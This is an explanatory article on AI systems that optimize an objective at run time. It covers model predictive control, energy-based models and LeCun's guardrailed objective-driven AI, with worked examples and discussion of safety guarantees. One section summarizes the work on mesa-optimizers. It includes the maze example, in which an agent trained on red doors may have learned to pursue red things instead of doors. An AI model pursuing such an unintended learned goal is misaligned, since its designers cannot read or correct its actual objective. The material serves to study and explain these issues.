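# AI systems that optimize an explicit objective at run time: model predictive control, energy-based models and objective-driven AI

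## What does it mean for a system to optimize while it runs?

A system that optimizes at run time compares candidate outputs against an objective each time it is used, and returns one that scores well. The objective is a function that gives every candidate a number. A satellite navigation device, for example, compares routes by travel time. In most machine learning, by contrast, a training process adjusts a function over many examples, and the finished function then turns each input directly into an output. When the outputs are actions, engineers call this function a trained policy.

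Three families of run-time optimizers have drawn most of the attention. Control engineers use model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of a plant or vehicle to plan a few moves ahead, carries out the first move, measures the result and plans again. Machine-learning researchers use energy-based models, which assign a low number, called the energy, to inputs and outputs that fit together, and produce outputs by searching for those with low energy. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the company AMI Labs, has proposed objective-driven AI. Such a system plans with a learned model of the world, and its objective includes guardrail terms that penalize outcomes the designers want it to avoid whatever the task. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) promised systems that are controllable and safe "by design,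 not by fine-tuning".

### Optimized systems and optimizing systems

Almost every AI system is a product of optimization, since training searches for good parameter values, but the trained system may or may not optimize anything when it runs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished the purpose for which a designer or training process optimized a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues by optimizing. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

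A bottle cap fails this test. Somebody searched through possible designs to find one that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself runs no search. Image classifiers generally fail it too, because training reduced their errors but the finished network just computes a label. The definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone can't establish whether something is an optimizer. Two chess programs could play the same move in every position, even if one looks ahead and the other reads its moves from an enormous table.

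Training can also produce a network that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is not specified by programmers but is whatever training found that gave good performance. The objective can be explicit in the sense that the network contains it and uses it for scoring, even if no person can read it. Model predictive control and LeCun's design meet a stricter standard, because people built the search deliberately and know where the objective is. Energy-based models are an intermediate case, because their builders can identify the energy function but its contents usually come from training.

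### A route planner and a memorized route

A route planner holds a road map with travel times, a destination, and a procedure for comparing routes. A driver who has learned one route by heart has memorized a list of directions: left at the church, second exit at the roundabout, over the bridge. The memorized route may well be the fastest, since the driver tried several over the years and kept the best. On an ordinary morning, someone watching from the pavement could not tell a car following the planner from one following the list.

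If the office then moves across town, only one entry in the planner has to change, and the next search over the same map can produce a route that nobody has ever driven. The memorized list still leads to the old office. No line in it represents the destination, so the driver can't just correct an entry and must learn another list. The planner and the list would differ in the same way if a new rule prohibited toll roads. But if a bridge closes and the map still shows it as open, the planner will send the car to it, just as the list does.

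It is fairer to compare the planner with a driver who knows thousands of routes and hears the destination before setting off. This driver can reach many unfamiliar addresses because they are near familiar ones. In a new city, the driver's success depends on how much of that knowledge still applies, while the planner needs only a map of the city and time to search it.

### Direct and amortized optimization

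In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) writes the problem common to these cases as one formula: given a context *x*, find the output *y* that minimizes *f*(*y*; *x*). For the driver, *x* is the starting point, the destination and the state of the roads, *y* is a route, and *f* is the travel time. A system can solve this problem from scratch for each *x*, or it can learn in advance to predict the solution.

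Beren Millidge made the same distinction for AI safety readers in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the company Conjecture. Millidge's formulas come from statistics, where the task is to infer an unknown quantity from data. In direct optimization, the system takes one data point and searches for the answer that minimizes a measure of mismatch with its probability model. It repeats the search for each new data point. In amortized optimization, a training process uses a dataset of problems paired with their solutions to search for the function parameters that bring the function's answers, on average, as close as possible to those solutions. Answering a new problem then takes one evaluation of the function.

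People confuse direct and amortized optimization because both formulas contain a minimization. Direct optimization minimizes over answers to the present problem while the system is in use. Amortized optimization minimizes over the parameters of a function, for all the training problems at once, and finishes before anyone uses the system. A direct optimizer therefore uses a reward to choose an action, whereas the amortized methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, use it only to update the policy.

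With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem it faces, while an amortized optimizer would arrive at the best summary of the solutions in its training data. In Millidge's example of chess, a tree-search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games. Millidge also expects amortized systems to be safer than direct optimizers.

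Amortization is attractive because it is fast. The name refers to spreading the heavy computation of training over every later use. Amos cites a small image model for which solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took about 8 seconds. A learned function produced solutions of the same quality in about 0.4 milliseconds, which Amos describes as a 25,000-fold speedup. A robot that must choose its next movement within milliseconds may have no time for the slower method. Amos says reinforcement-learning researchers almost always use a learned policy because they need actions to be computed quickly.

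### The four parts of a run-time optimizer

Run-time optimizers have four parts: a model that predicts what would follow from each candidate output, an objective that scores the prediction, constraints that rule out some candidates, and a search procedure that proposes candidates and keeps the good ones. In LeCun's lecture slides, these are a world model that predicts the state resulting from an imagined sequence of actions, a task objective that measures the distance to the goal, guardrail objectives meant to ensure safety, and a procedure that looks for the sequence with the lowest total across the objectives. The design allows different search procedures, such as following the slope of the objective downhill or exploring a tree of possible moves as chess programs do.

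In some systems, one component fills two roles. An energy-based model that matches captions to photographs needs no separate forecast of the future, because the energy function alone determines whether a caption fits. A single cost function can also express both objectives and constraints. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the two fields, defines a cost for each state and action that may be any real number or infinity. An infinite cost works as a hard constraint, since a plan that incurs it is worse than every plan with a finite total. A finite penalty works as a soft constraint, which a plan may violate but which then adds to its total cost.

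Suppose the toll road takes 40 minutes and the free road takes 46. With a 5-minute penalty on tolls, the toll road scores 45 and the planner still chooses it. With a 10-minute penalty, the toll road scores 50 and the planner chooses the free road. With an infinite penalty, the planner never chooses the toll road as long as some free road exists, however slow.

Control engineers call the scoring function a cost and minimize it, while reinforcement learning researchers call it a reward and maximize it. The reward of a step is its cost with the sign reversed, as Bertsekas (2018) notes in a list of equivalent terms in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The roads of 40 and 46 minutes have rewards of −40 and −46, so the 40-minute road is better under either convention.

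The equivalence also holds for whole sequences. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) adds up the cost of every future step, multiplying the cost at step *t* by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later steps count for less. The expected total is the negative of the value in reinforcement learning. One small difference between the fields is that control engineers often set the cost to zero at the target and make it positive elsewhere.

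Energy plays the same role. LeCun describes an energy function *F*(*x*, *y*) that is low when *x* and *y* are compatible and higher when they are not. Energy may have nothing to do with effort or loss, but a search treats candidates with lower energy as better, just as a planner does with shorter travel times.

### A difference of degree

Many systems combine search with learned shortcuts. A second post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, recommends treating direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum, and Amos's definitions show how a designer can move along it. Unlike a fully amortized model, a semi-amortized model still uses the objective after training. In one standard version, the system starts from a learned guess and improves it in *K* small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective. If *K* is zero, the system returns the guess without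 optimizing at run time. As *K* grows, the output depends more on the objective and less on the guess.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo combine the two in another way. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a neural network scores the possible moves and the program explores only those that look best, which keeps the tree of possibilities from growing too large. He says a pure language model does not search, since it produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another. If a second network rates many finished answers and picks the best, the two together perform what he calls a very primitive form of search. Millidge sees a basic kind of planning even in a single model that writes out its reasoning step by step.

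People shift along the same spectrum. They handle familiar tasks out of habit, and they plan when a task is new and they have the energy for it.

A trained policy may also contain one of the four parts even if nobody put it there. *General agents need world models* proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The driver with thousands of routes would therefore have something like a map, but the theorem doesn't show that the driver ever searches it. A real system's place on the spectrum depends on how much its output would change if someone altered only the objective.

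### The safety claim

Unlike the memorized list, the route planner has a written goal and a procedure that works from it. The argument that run-time optimizers are safer starts from this difference. It rests on three claims: people can read the objective, people can edit it, and the system will do what the objective specifies.

Designers should be able to read the objective and tell from its terms, before the system acts, which outcomes it will prefer. *Dream to Drive* (2025), a vehicle-control paper by researchers outside LeCun's circle, makes a related case. It describes planners as more interpretable than policies that simply map each observation to an action, and as potentially safer because people can more easily condition their behavior. But it attributes the interpretability to the simulated futures. An engineer who looks at a predicted trajectory is inspecting the model's output,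 which is useful but different from reading the objective.

Editing an objective means changing one of its terms so that the system's behavior changes accordingly, without retraining, as it does when someone enters a new destination in the route planner. LeCun's slides call the guardrail terms "immutable", so only designers can edit them, before release, while users set the task afterwards. Presumably "immutable" also means that neither learning nor the system's own actions can alter the guardrails after release. An engineer can edit an objective without being able to read it, for example by swapping one neural network for another as the energy function without understanding either.

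LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, disagree about whether AI systems should pursue goals. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that it is possible to build AI systems without "hidden goals", and he favours systems that model the world over agents that pursue goals. LeCun wrote in a post, reproduced in the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that AI systems should have goals and that designers should build them so that "they can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". He counts guardrails among those goals and says the system must respect them "by construction". AMI Labs likewise says it aims to build systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

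This statement has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the system finds the plan that scores best by its own predictions. *Dream to Drive* makes this weaker claim when it says that planning is guaranteed to maximize the *estimated* reward. The safety claim needs the strong reading, on which what then happens in the world also scores well and stays within the guardrails.

People also write an objective for a trained policy, but they write it for the training process. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the policy's outputs no longer depend on that objective. To learn what the policy aims at, people must infer it from the policy's behavior or study its internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the goal that an observer would recover from behavior by perfect inference. In a thin sense everything has a behavioral objective,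 even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

Even when a system's behavior points to a goal, it can fit more than one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its behavior in training fits both equally well. An observer could tell which it learned only by putting the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

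## How does model predictive control choose an action?

A model predictive controller carries out only the first action of each plan, then measures the system's state and plans again. Each new plan ends one step later than the last, so engineers also call the method receding-horizon control.

### The optimization problem

The state *x* holds the numbers needed to predict what comes next, such as the position and speed of a cart. The action *u* is what the controller can set, such as the cart's acceleration. A model *f* gives the next state, *x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>, *u*<sub>*k*</sub>). For a horizon of *N* steps, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2022), in the textbook *Model Predictive Control*, define the problem as finding the actions *u*<sub>0</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub> that minimize

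ℓ(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *u*<sub>0</sub>) + ℓ(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ(*x*<sub>*N*−1</sub>, *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub>) + *V*<sub>f</sub>(*x*<sub>*N*</sub>).

The controller measures the first state, *x*<sub>0</sub>, and uses the model to predict the rest. The stage cost ℓ penalizes each step of the plan, typically for distance from a target and for effort. The terminal cost *V*<sub>f</sub> penalizes the plan's final state and represents the cost of everything afterwards. The plan must also keep every action within limits, such as a motor's maximum force, and every state within limits, such as a maximum speed. Many designs add a terminal constraint, which requires the final state to lie in a chosen region around the target.

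Lee's lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), advise choosing a horizon long enough to cover the important consequences of the first action. For braking, that includes the time needed to stop. If the horizon is too short, an action can look good even though it leads to a difficult situation later. A longer horizon makes the problem larger, and the controller has to solve it before the next action is due. A short average solving time is not enough, because even one late answer may be based on an outdated state.

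### A worked example

One of the textbook's examples is small enough to solve by hand. The state follows *x*′ = *x* + *u*, the action must lie between −1 and 1, and the target is zero. The horizon is two steps and the cost is the sum of squared states and actions, *x*<sub>0</sub>² + *x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>² + *u*<sub>0</sub>² + *u*<sub>1</sub>². (The textbook halves this sum, which leaves the best plan unchanged.)

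Since *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>0</sub> + *u*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>0</sub> + *u*<sub>0</sub> + *u*<sub>1</sub>, the cost depends only on the starting state and the two actions. If we ignore the limit for now, setting both derivatives to zero gives 3*u*<sub>0</sub> + *u*<sub>1</sub> = −2*x*<sub>0</sub> and *u*<sub>0</sub> + 2*u*<sub>1</sub> = −*x*<sub>0</sub>, so *u*<sub>0</sub> = −0.6*x*<sub>0</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> = −0.2*x*<sub>0</sub>. From *x*<sub>0</sub> = 4, the actions would be −2.4 and −0.8, and the state would go to 1.6 and then 0.8, at a total cost of 25.6.

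The limit rules out −2.4. Cutting the first action to −1 and leaving the second at −0.8 gives a plan with a cost of 31.48. Solving the problem again with the limit included gives the plan (−1, −1), which takes the state to 3 and then 2 and has a cost of 31. The second action is larger than before to make up for the smaller first action. For this reason, Lee recommends including motor limits in the optimization instead of clipping its answer afterwards, so that the optimizer can start braking early, while the motors still have enough force.

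The controller applies −1 and the model predicts a state of 3. Suppose a disturbance leaves the state at 3.2 instead. The controller drops the rest of its plan and solves the problem again from 3.2. With no further disturbances, the run continues like this:

| Measured state | New plan | Action applied | Predicted next state | Actual next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 3 | 3.2 |
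| 3.2 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.2 | (−1, −0.6) | −1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | (−0.72, −0.24) | −0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The plan made at 3.2 had −1 as its second action, and the controller did apply −1 at that step, but only because solving the new problem gave the same answer. The plan made at 2.2 had −0.6 as its second action, and the controller replaced it with −0.72. A finite-horizon plan doesn't account for anything after its last step, so its later actions tend to be too weak, but the controller never has to use them.

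### The same behaviour as a stored rule

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl solve this problem for every starting state *x* at once. The first action is always −0.6*x*, limited to the range −1 to 1. An engineer could replace the model, the cost function and the solver with this rule and get exactly the same behaviour. The rule would then work like a trained policy. For most larger problems nobody can compute the whole rule, and model predictive control is useful because it needs only the action for the current state.

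The objective cannot be recovered from the stored rule alone. A second controller that plans only one step ahead and minimizes *u*² + 1.5(*x* + *u*)² also chooses −0.6*x*, with the same cut-offs, so the two controllers act identically in every state. If engineers then double the weight on the action terms in both objectives, the factor 0.6 falls to 5/11 (about 0.45) in the two-step controller and 3/7 (about 0.43) in the one-step controller. Someone who had only the stored rule could not tell which new factor to use.

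### Which errors replanning corrects

The controller solves the problem again at every step so that it can use feedback. If the model were exact and nothing disturbed the system, the controller could solve one problem over the whole task and carry out the resulting actions without measuring the system again.

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl measure the benefit of feedback on the same system without action limits, starting from *x* = 1. The controller's model leaves out a disturbance that pushes the state by +1 at every step in one run and by −1 in another. The final states of the two runs differ by 6 when the controller carries out a fixed three-step plan, but by 3.4 when it chooses each action from the current state, even though its model still omits the disturbance. Over *N* steps, the gap grows as 2*N* under a fixed plan and levels off at about 3.24 under feedback.

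So feedback limits the error but does not remove it. In the worked example, a constant push of 0.2 missing from the model would hold the state at 1/3, where the controller's action of −0.2 cancels the push. A constant push of 1.2 would be stronger than any permitted action, and the state would grow forever no matter how often the controller replanned.

Lee makes the same point with a cart approaching a wall at 1 metre per second. If the cart can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, it needs at least 0.25 metres to stop. If it has only 0.15 metres left before it reaches the required safety distance, every permitted action will bring it too close to the wall. Replanning cannot prevent this because it does not let the cart brake any harder.

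Replanning also does not repair a badly chosen objective. For example, a system might double its state at each step unless the controller acts, *x*′ = 2*x* + *u*, while a one-step controller minimizes *x*² + *u*². The action cannot change the present state, and the cost does not include the next one, so the best action is always zero. The controller solves each optimization problem exactly, but the state keeps doubling. Adding a terminal cost *s*(*x*′)² makes the state shrink only if *s* is large enough. With *s* = 0.5 the state still grows by a third at each step, and with *s* = 3 it halves. Lee derives the general condition for this kind of system, which here is *s* > 1.

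### What the guarantees assume

The safety claim holds only if good predicted scores lead to good outcomes in the world. Control theory has proofs of this kind for two properties, under stated assumptions. *Recursive feasibility* means that if the controller can find a plan within all the limits now, it can find one at every later step. *Asymptotic stability* means that a state starting near the target stays near it and eventually converges to it.

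*Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) is a standard reference for these proofs. The usual method is to choose a terminal set around the target and a simple backup rule for acting inside it. From any state in the set, the rule must obey the limits, keep the state in the set, and reduce the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step.

The worked example doesn't meet the last condition, but it is still stable, according to the textbook. The conditions are sufficient for stability, but not necessary. To meet them, an engineer could raise the terminal cost from *x*² to 2*x*², require the plan to end between −2 and 2, and choose the backup rule *u* = −*x*/2. Inside that interval, the backup action never exceeds 1 in size and halves the state. This lowers the terminal cost by 1.5*x*², which is more than the stage cost of 1.25*x*².

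From *x* = 4, the plan (−1, −1) just reaches the interval, at 2. After the first action the state is 3, if the model is right. The controller can then build a new plan without any search by keeping the unused −1, which leads to 2, and adding the backup action for state 2, which is also −1 and leads to 1. This plan obeys every limit, so a feasible plan exists, and the same construction works at each later step.

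The controller is stable because the optimal cost falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost. The plan from 4 cost 35, of which 17 was for the step just taken, so the plan built from its remainder must cost at most 18, and in fact costs 17. The optimizer can only match or improve on that plan. Since the optimal cost can't go below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and the state therefore converges to the target.

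This proof assumes that the model is exact, the measurement is correct, the limits do not change and the solver finishes. If a disturbance had left the state at 4.2 instead of 3, no two permitted actions could have brought it into the interval, so the controller would have had no feasible plan. Lee says designers should decide beforehand what the controller should do in that case, such as follow the rest of an earlier plan that they have checked, switch to a backup controller or make a controlled stop. None of these options is safe from every state.

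Terminal constraints also have drawbacks. The simplest one requires every plan to end exactly at the target. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this prevents short-sighted plans but makes the controller suboptimal and may require a longer horizon. From *x* = 4 with actions of at most 1, for instance, a plan would need at least four steps. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) instead add a weighted tail of further steps to the objective, which the controller also optimizes. They prove feasibility and stability for a region of starting states that grows with the weight. With a large enough weight, the region includes every state that the controller can bring close to the target within the horizon.

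A stable controller can fail under very small disturbances. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl give the example of a two-variable system whose controller brings every state to the target in two steps when there is no disturbance. A constant disturbance, however small, makes the state grow without limit. This can't happen when the optimal cost changes continuously with the state, as it does for linear systems with linear constraints. The theorem behind this result shows that some size of disturbance is tolerable, but not what that size is.

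### Robust model predictive control

Robust model predictive control starts from a stated bound on the disturbance and aims to satisfy every constraint for any disturbance within that bound. The direct approach imposes the constraints separately for each possible sequence of disturbances. By the textbook's estimate, this can produce more than a million constraints in a process-control application.

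The textbook's preferred alternative is tube-based control, in which the controller plans a nominal path as if there were no disturbances, and a simple feedback rule pulls the actual state back towards it. Engineers calculate in advance how far the actual state can drift from this path, and tighten the limits on the path by that margin. At run time, the controller then solves a problem about as large as the one in ordinary model predictive control.

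In the worked example, suppose disturbances never exceed 0.2 and the feedback rule subtracts half the gap between the actual and nominal states. Each step halves the gap and then adds at most 0.2, so the gap never exceeds 0.4. The corrections use up to 0.2 of the available action, so the nominal plan must keep its actions between −0.8 and 0.8. If the actual state must stay below 5, the nominal state must stay below 4.6. With disturbances of up to 1, the gap could reach 2 and the corrections could use the entire range of actions, leaving none for the plan.

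The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed bound. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl warn that these controllers may also fail when the real disturbance exceeds that bound, and that a plant may still need fault detection and recovery procedures. Where no bound exists, stochastic model predictive control requires the limits to hold with a chosen probability. Lee points out that a 99 percent chance of staying within a limit at each step does not guarantee a 99 percent chance of staying within it throughout a run.

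### Searching through a neural network

In the worked example, the cost has a single minimum, or lowest point, which standard solvers find reliably. A nonlinear model can produce a cost with many local minima, and a neural network usually does. The model may also predict quantities that aren't physical. In many recent robot planners, one network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how an action will change that list. The cost is the distance between the predicted final list and the list for a picture of the goal.

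Gradient descent is one way to search such a model. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) start from a random sequence of actions and run it through the model to get the predicted distance from the goal. They then calculate how a small change in each action would alter that distance, shift all the actions slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. Training a network uses the same calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the actions change. A single sequence can get stuck where no small change improves it, even though better sequences exist, so planners may start from many. A baseline in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) improves 300 sequences in parallel, usually for ten steps, and executes the one that scores best.

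The cross-entropy method needs no gradients. It samples plans at random and gradually concentrates the sampling where costs are low. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which plans with a learned model of this kind, uses it as follows:

1. Give every action in the plan a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 plans from these distributions.
3. Run each plan through the model and compute its cost.
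4. Keep the 30 cheapest plans, called the elites, and reset each distribution to the elites' mean and variance.
5. Return to step 2, for up to 30 rounds, then take the final mean as the plan.

In the worked example, starting from *x* = 4 with samples clipped to the permitted range, the first round would scatter plans around (0, 0). The lowest-cost plans would lie towards (−1, −1), so the next round would sample around them with a smaller spread, and the mean would approach the answer that algebra gives directly. The full procedure simulates 9,000 plans to make one decision. It can still settle on a local minimum that isn't the global one, and it becomes harder to use as the number of actions grows. A related method, path-integral control, weights all the samples by their cost, whereas the cross-entropy method keeps only the lowest-cost ones.

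The search method affects how well the chosen actions work as well as how quickly they are found. On a simulated maze, Agrawal and colleagues found that gradient descent reduced the model's predicted distance but not the true distance in the simulator, whereas the cross-entropy method reduced both. They then trained the model further on inputs altered to make its predictions as bad as possible. After that, gradient descent matched or beat the cross-entropy method on their tasks in a tenth of the time.

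These planners also differ in how much of a plan they carry out. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) runs 15 rounds and executes the first action of the best sequence. The planner in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) stops after three rounds, executes a block of two actions and plans again. LeWorldModel carries out its whole plan of 25 time steps before it replans. The paper also calls this model predictive control, but during those 25 steps the planner gets none of the feedback that made the difference between 6 and 3.4 above.

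A planner that replans often can save computation by reusing its previous plan. *CLAW* (2026) starts each search from the unused part of that plan. It also replaces every sampled action with the most similar one from a reference set of actions like those in the model's training data. Otherwise, the search could pick actions unlike any in that data, for which the model's predictions are unreliable.

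## How does an energy-based model produce an answer?

An energy-based model answers an input *x* by keeping *x* fixed and searching for a *y* whose energy *E*(*x*, *y*) is low. Low energy means that *x* and *y* fit together. The answer *y* can be a caption, the next word of a text, a completed puzzle or a sequence of actions.

The search method depends on the kind of answer, as Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. If there are only a few possible labels, the model can compute the energy of each and choose the label with the lowest. If *y* varies continuously, it can use gradient descent, and if *y* is a discrete structure, it needs a combinatorial search. As in planning, the search can get stuck in a local minimum, so the answer may depend on where the search starts.

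### A worked example

Take *E*(*x*, *y*) = (*y*² − *x*)² and the input *x* = 4. The energy is zero at *y* = 2 and *y* = −2 and positive everywhere else, so there are two correct answers. Its slope in *y* is 4*y*(*y*² − *x*). Gradient descent subtracts a fixed fraction of the slope, here 0.05, from *y* at each step:

| Step | *y* | Energy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.07 | −9.22 |
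| 2 | 2.06 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.03 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The search overshoots 2, then approaches it from alternating sides. Starting from *y* = −1, it would reach −2 in the same way. If the step-size fraction is above 0.0625, errors near 2 grow with each step and the search doesn't settle there.

Suppose an ordinary network outputs *y* directly, and its training data pair the input 4 with 2 half the time and with −2 the other half. If training minimizes the average squared error, the network will output 0. Outputting 0 gives a squared error of 4 every time, whereas outputting 2 gives an error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. But 0 is not a solution, and its energy of 16 is the highest of any point between the two solutions.

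Dai and Du treat an ordinary network as a special case of an energy-based model. If the network computes *f*(*x*), the matching energy is (*y* − *f*(*x*))², up to a constant factor. Its only minimum is at *y* = *f*(*x*), so one evaluation of the network finds the answer without a search. A general energy can have a separate minimum for each good answer. It can also be used to find *x* from *y*. With *y* fixed at 3, the function in the example is lowest at *x* = 9.

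### From Hopfield networks to a general framework

The idea comes from models of memory. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1, with connections of equal strength in both directions. Two units joined by a positive connection lower the energy when they agree. With two units and a connection of strength 1, the energy is −1 if they match and 1 if they differ. The units update one at a time, each taking the value that gives the lower energy, until no single change would reduce it further. The final pattern can be a stored memory, which the network recovers when it starts from a damaged copy.

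The Boltzmann machine, from 1985, makes these updates random, so in the long run the network visits each state with a probability proportional to e<sup>−*E*</sup>. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) traces the 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning by LeCun and colleagues back to these two networks. The tutorial presented energies as a general way to build learning systems, including systems that never compute a probability. Dai and Du describe most of machine learning in these terms, from image classifiers to planners. In their account, methods differ in the energy they use, how they search or sample, and how they fit the energy to data.

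### Training the landscape

Nobody can write a formula like (*y*² − *x*)² for how well a caption fits a photograph, so a neural network takes the photograph and caption as input and outputs the energy. Training adjusts the network's weights.

Training must lower the energy of correct pairs and keep the energy of incorrect pairs high. If it only lowered the energy of correct pairs, the network could end up giving every pair the same low energy, and any caption would fit any photograph. Researchers call this failure collapse.

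One approach turns energies into probabilities, so that the model can return a random draw from the possible answers instead of the lowest-energy one. The probability of *y* given *x* is e<sup>−*E*(*x*, *y*)</sup> divided by a normalizing constant *Z*(*x*), which is the sum of e<sup>−*E*</sup> over all possible answers. This sum is rarely feasible to compute. For example, a 9-by-9 grid with a digit from 1 to 9 in each cell has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible fillings. Comparing two answers to the same question doesn't require *Z*, because it is the same for both, but training does, because making the correct answer more probable means making the others less probable.

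Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, with equal energy, so each has probability 1/3, and A is correct. A gradient step on the standard loss, the negative logarithm of A's probability, lowers A's energy by 2/3 of the learning rate and raises the energies of B and C by 1/3 of it each. When there are too many candidates to list, training draws samples from the model's current distribution and raises their energy while lowering that of the real data. Methods that lower the energy of data and raise the energy of other points are called contrastive.

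Drawing those samples takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a long search. A method that needs less computation mixes one real example with several fakes from a fixed source and trains the model to pick out the real one. The normalizing constant cancels in this comparison. But Dai and Du warn that the model learns little about the data if the fakes are too easy to spot.

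Contrastive methods also work poorly for large outputs, because the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a regularized method, which shapes the energy landscape without raising the energy of individual wrong answers. Training starts from a random guess, takes a few gradient steps on the energy, and compares the end point with the correct answer. It then adjusts the network so that the same steps would end closer to that answer. A flat landscape would give a large error because the guess would never move. This method requires extra computation, because training has to calculate gradients of gradients.

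This kind of training specifies where the search should end but not what the energy should be there. Dai and Du add that it doesn't guarantee better answers when the search runs longer than in training. The training can also bring back the problem of the two square roots. A random starting guess doesn't indicate whether the training pair will hold 2 or −2, so if the loss is squared error, the best end point is again 0. Gladstone and colleagues report that their models have trouble with data with many separate modes, or clusters of good answers, and suspect that their training favors energy landscapes with a single valley.

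### Adding energies to combine requirements

The sum of two energies over the same output is low only where both are low. In the simplest case, each energy is 0 for outputs that meet its requirement and a large number *C* for all others. The sum is then 0 for outputs that meet both requirements and at least *C* for the rest.

Dai and Du illustrate this with the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. In an experiment by Oarga and Du, the network learns an energy for a single row, which is low if the row holds exactly one queen and high otherwise. To solve a whole board, the system adds up one such energy for every row, column and diagonal and searches for an arrangement with a low total. Placing all eight queens along the main diagonal puts one in every row and column, but the high energy for that diagonal makes the total high.

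The training data therefore need to cover each kind of requirement but not every combination. If an image has five attributes with four possible values each, the model has to learn 20 single conditions rather than 1,024 combinations. Oarga and Du used the same approach for logic problems and for coloring the points of a network so that neighbors differ. On most of these benchmarks, the summed energies outperformed networks trained to output whole solutions, including on problems larger than any in training.

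The sum is harder to search than its parts. In the square-root example, a designer who wants only the positive root could add a penalty of 5*y*² whenever *y* is negative. The total is then lowest only at 2. But a search that starts at −1 gets stuck at about −1.22, where the total is 13.75 and any small change raises it, even though neither energy has a minimum there by itself. Oarga and Du deal with this problem by moving many candidates at once, discarding those with high energy, copying those with low energy and adding random noise.

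Separately trained energies also have no common scale, so someone has to choose a weight for each. Each energy must be accurate where the total is low, but that region may contain few of its training examples. The search can then end at a point that scores well only because one of the terms is wrong. LeCun's guardrail terms are added to the objective in the same way.

### Energy-Based Transformers

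Gladstone and colleagues built energy-based models on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An ordinary language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token in one pass. An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) instead takes the text and a candidate set of probabilities, initially random, and outputs an energy. It then adjusts the candidate in the direction that lowers the energy and repeats the process.

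The model can use extra computation on a token either by taking more steps or by refining several random candidates and keeping the one with the lowest energy. The second option uses the energy to check the model's own answers, so it needs no separate network to grade them.

As Gladstone and colleagues increased the data, model size or computation, the error of EBTs fell up to 35 percent faster than that of a standard recipe called Transformer++. Extra computation at run time improved EBTs' results on language tasks by up to 29 percent, while Transformer++ can't use extra computation on a single token. Language models usually get more computation by writing out their reasoning, but the models in these experiments, which had at most 800 million parameters, were too small to benefit from that, so the study doesn't compare the two methods.

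A faster rate of improvement is also not the same as a better model. Gladstone and colleagues compared two models with identical training setups by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better:

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
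| BIG-bench Math QA | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| BIG-bench Dyck Languages (matching brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

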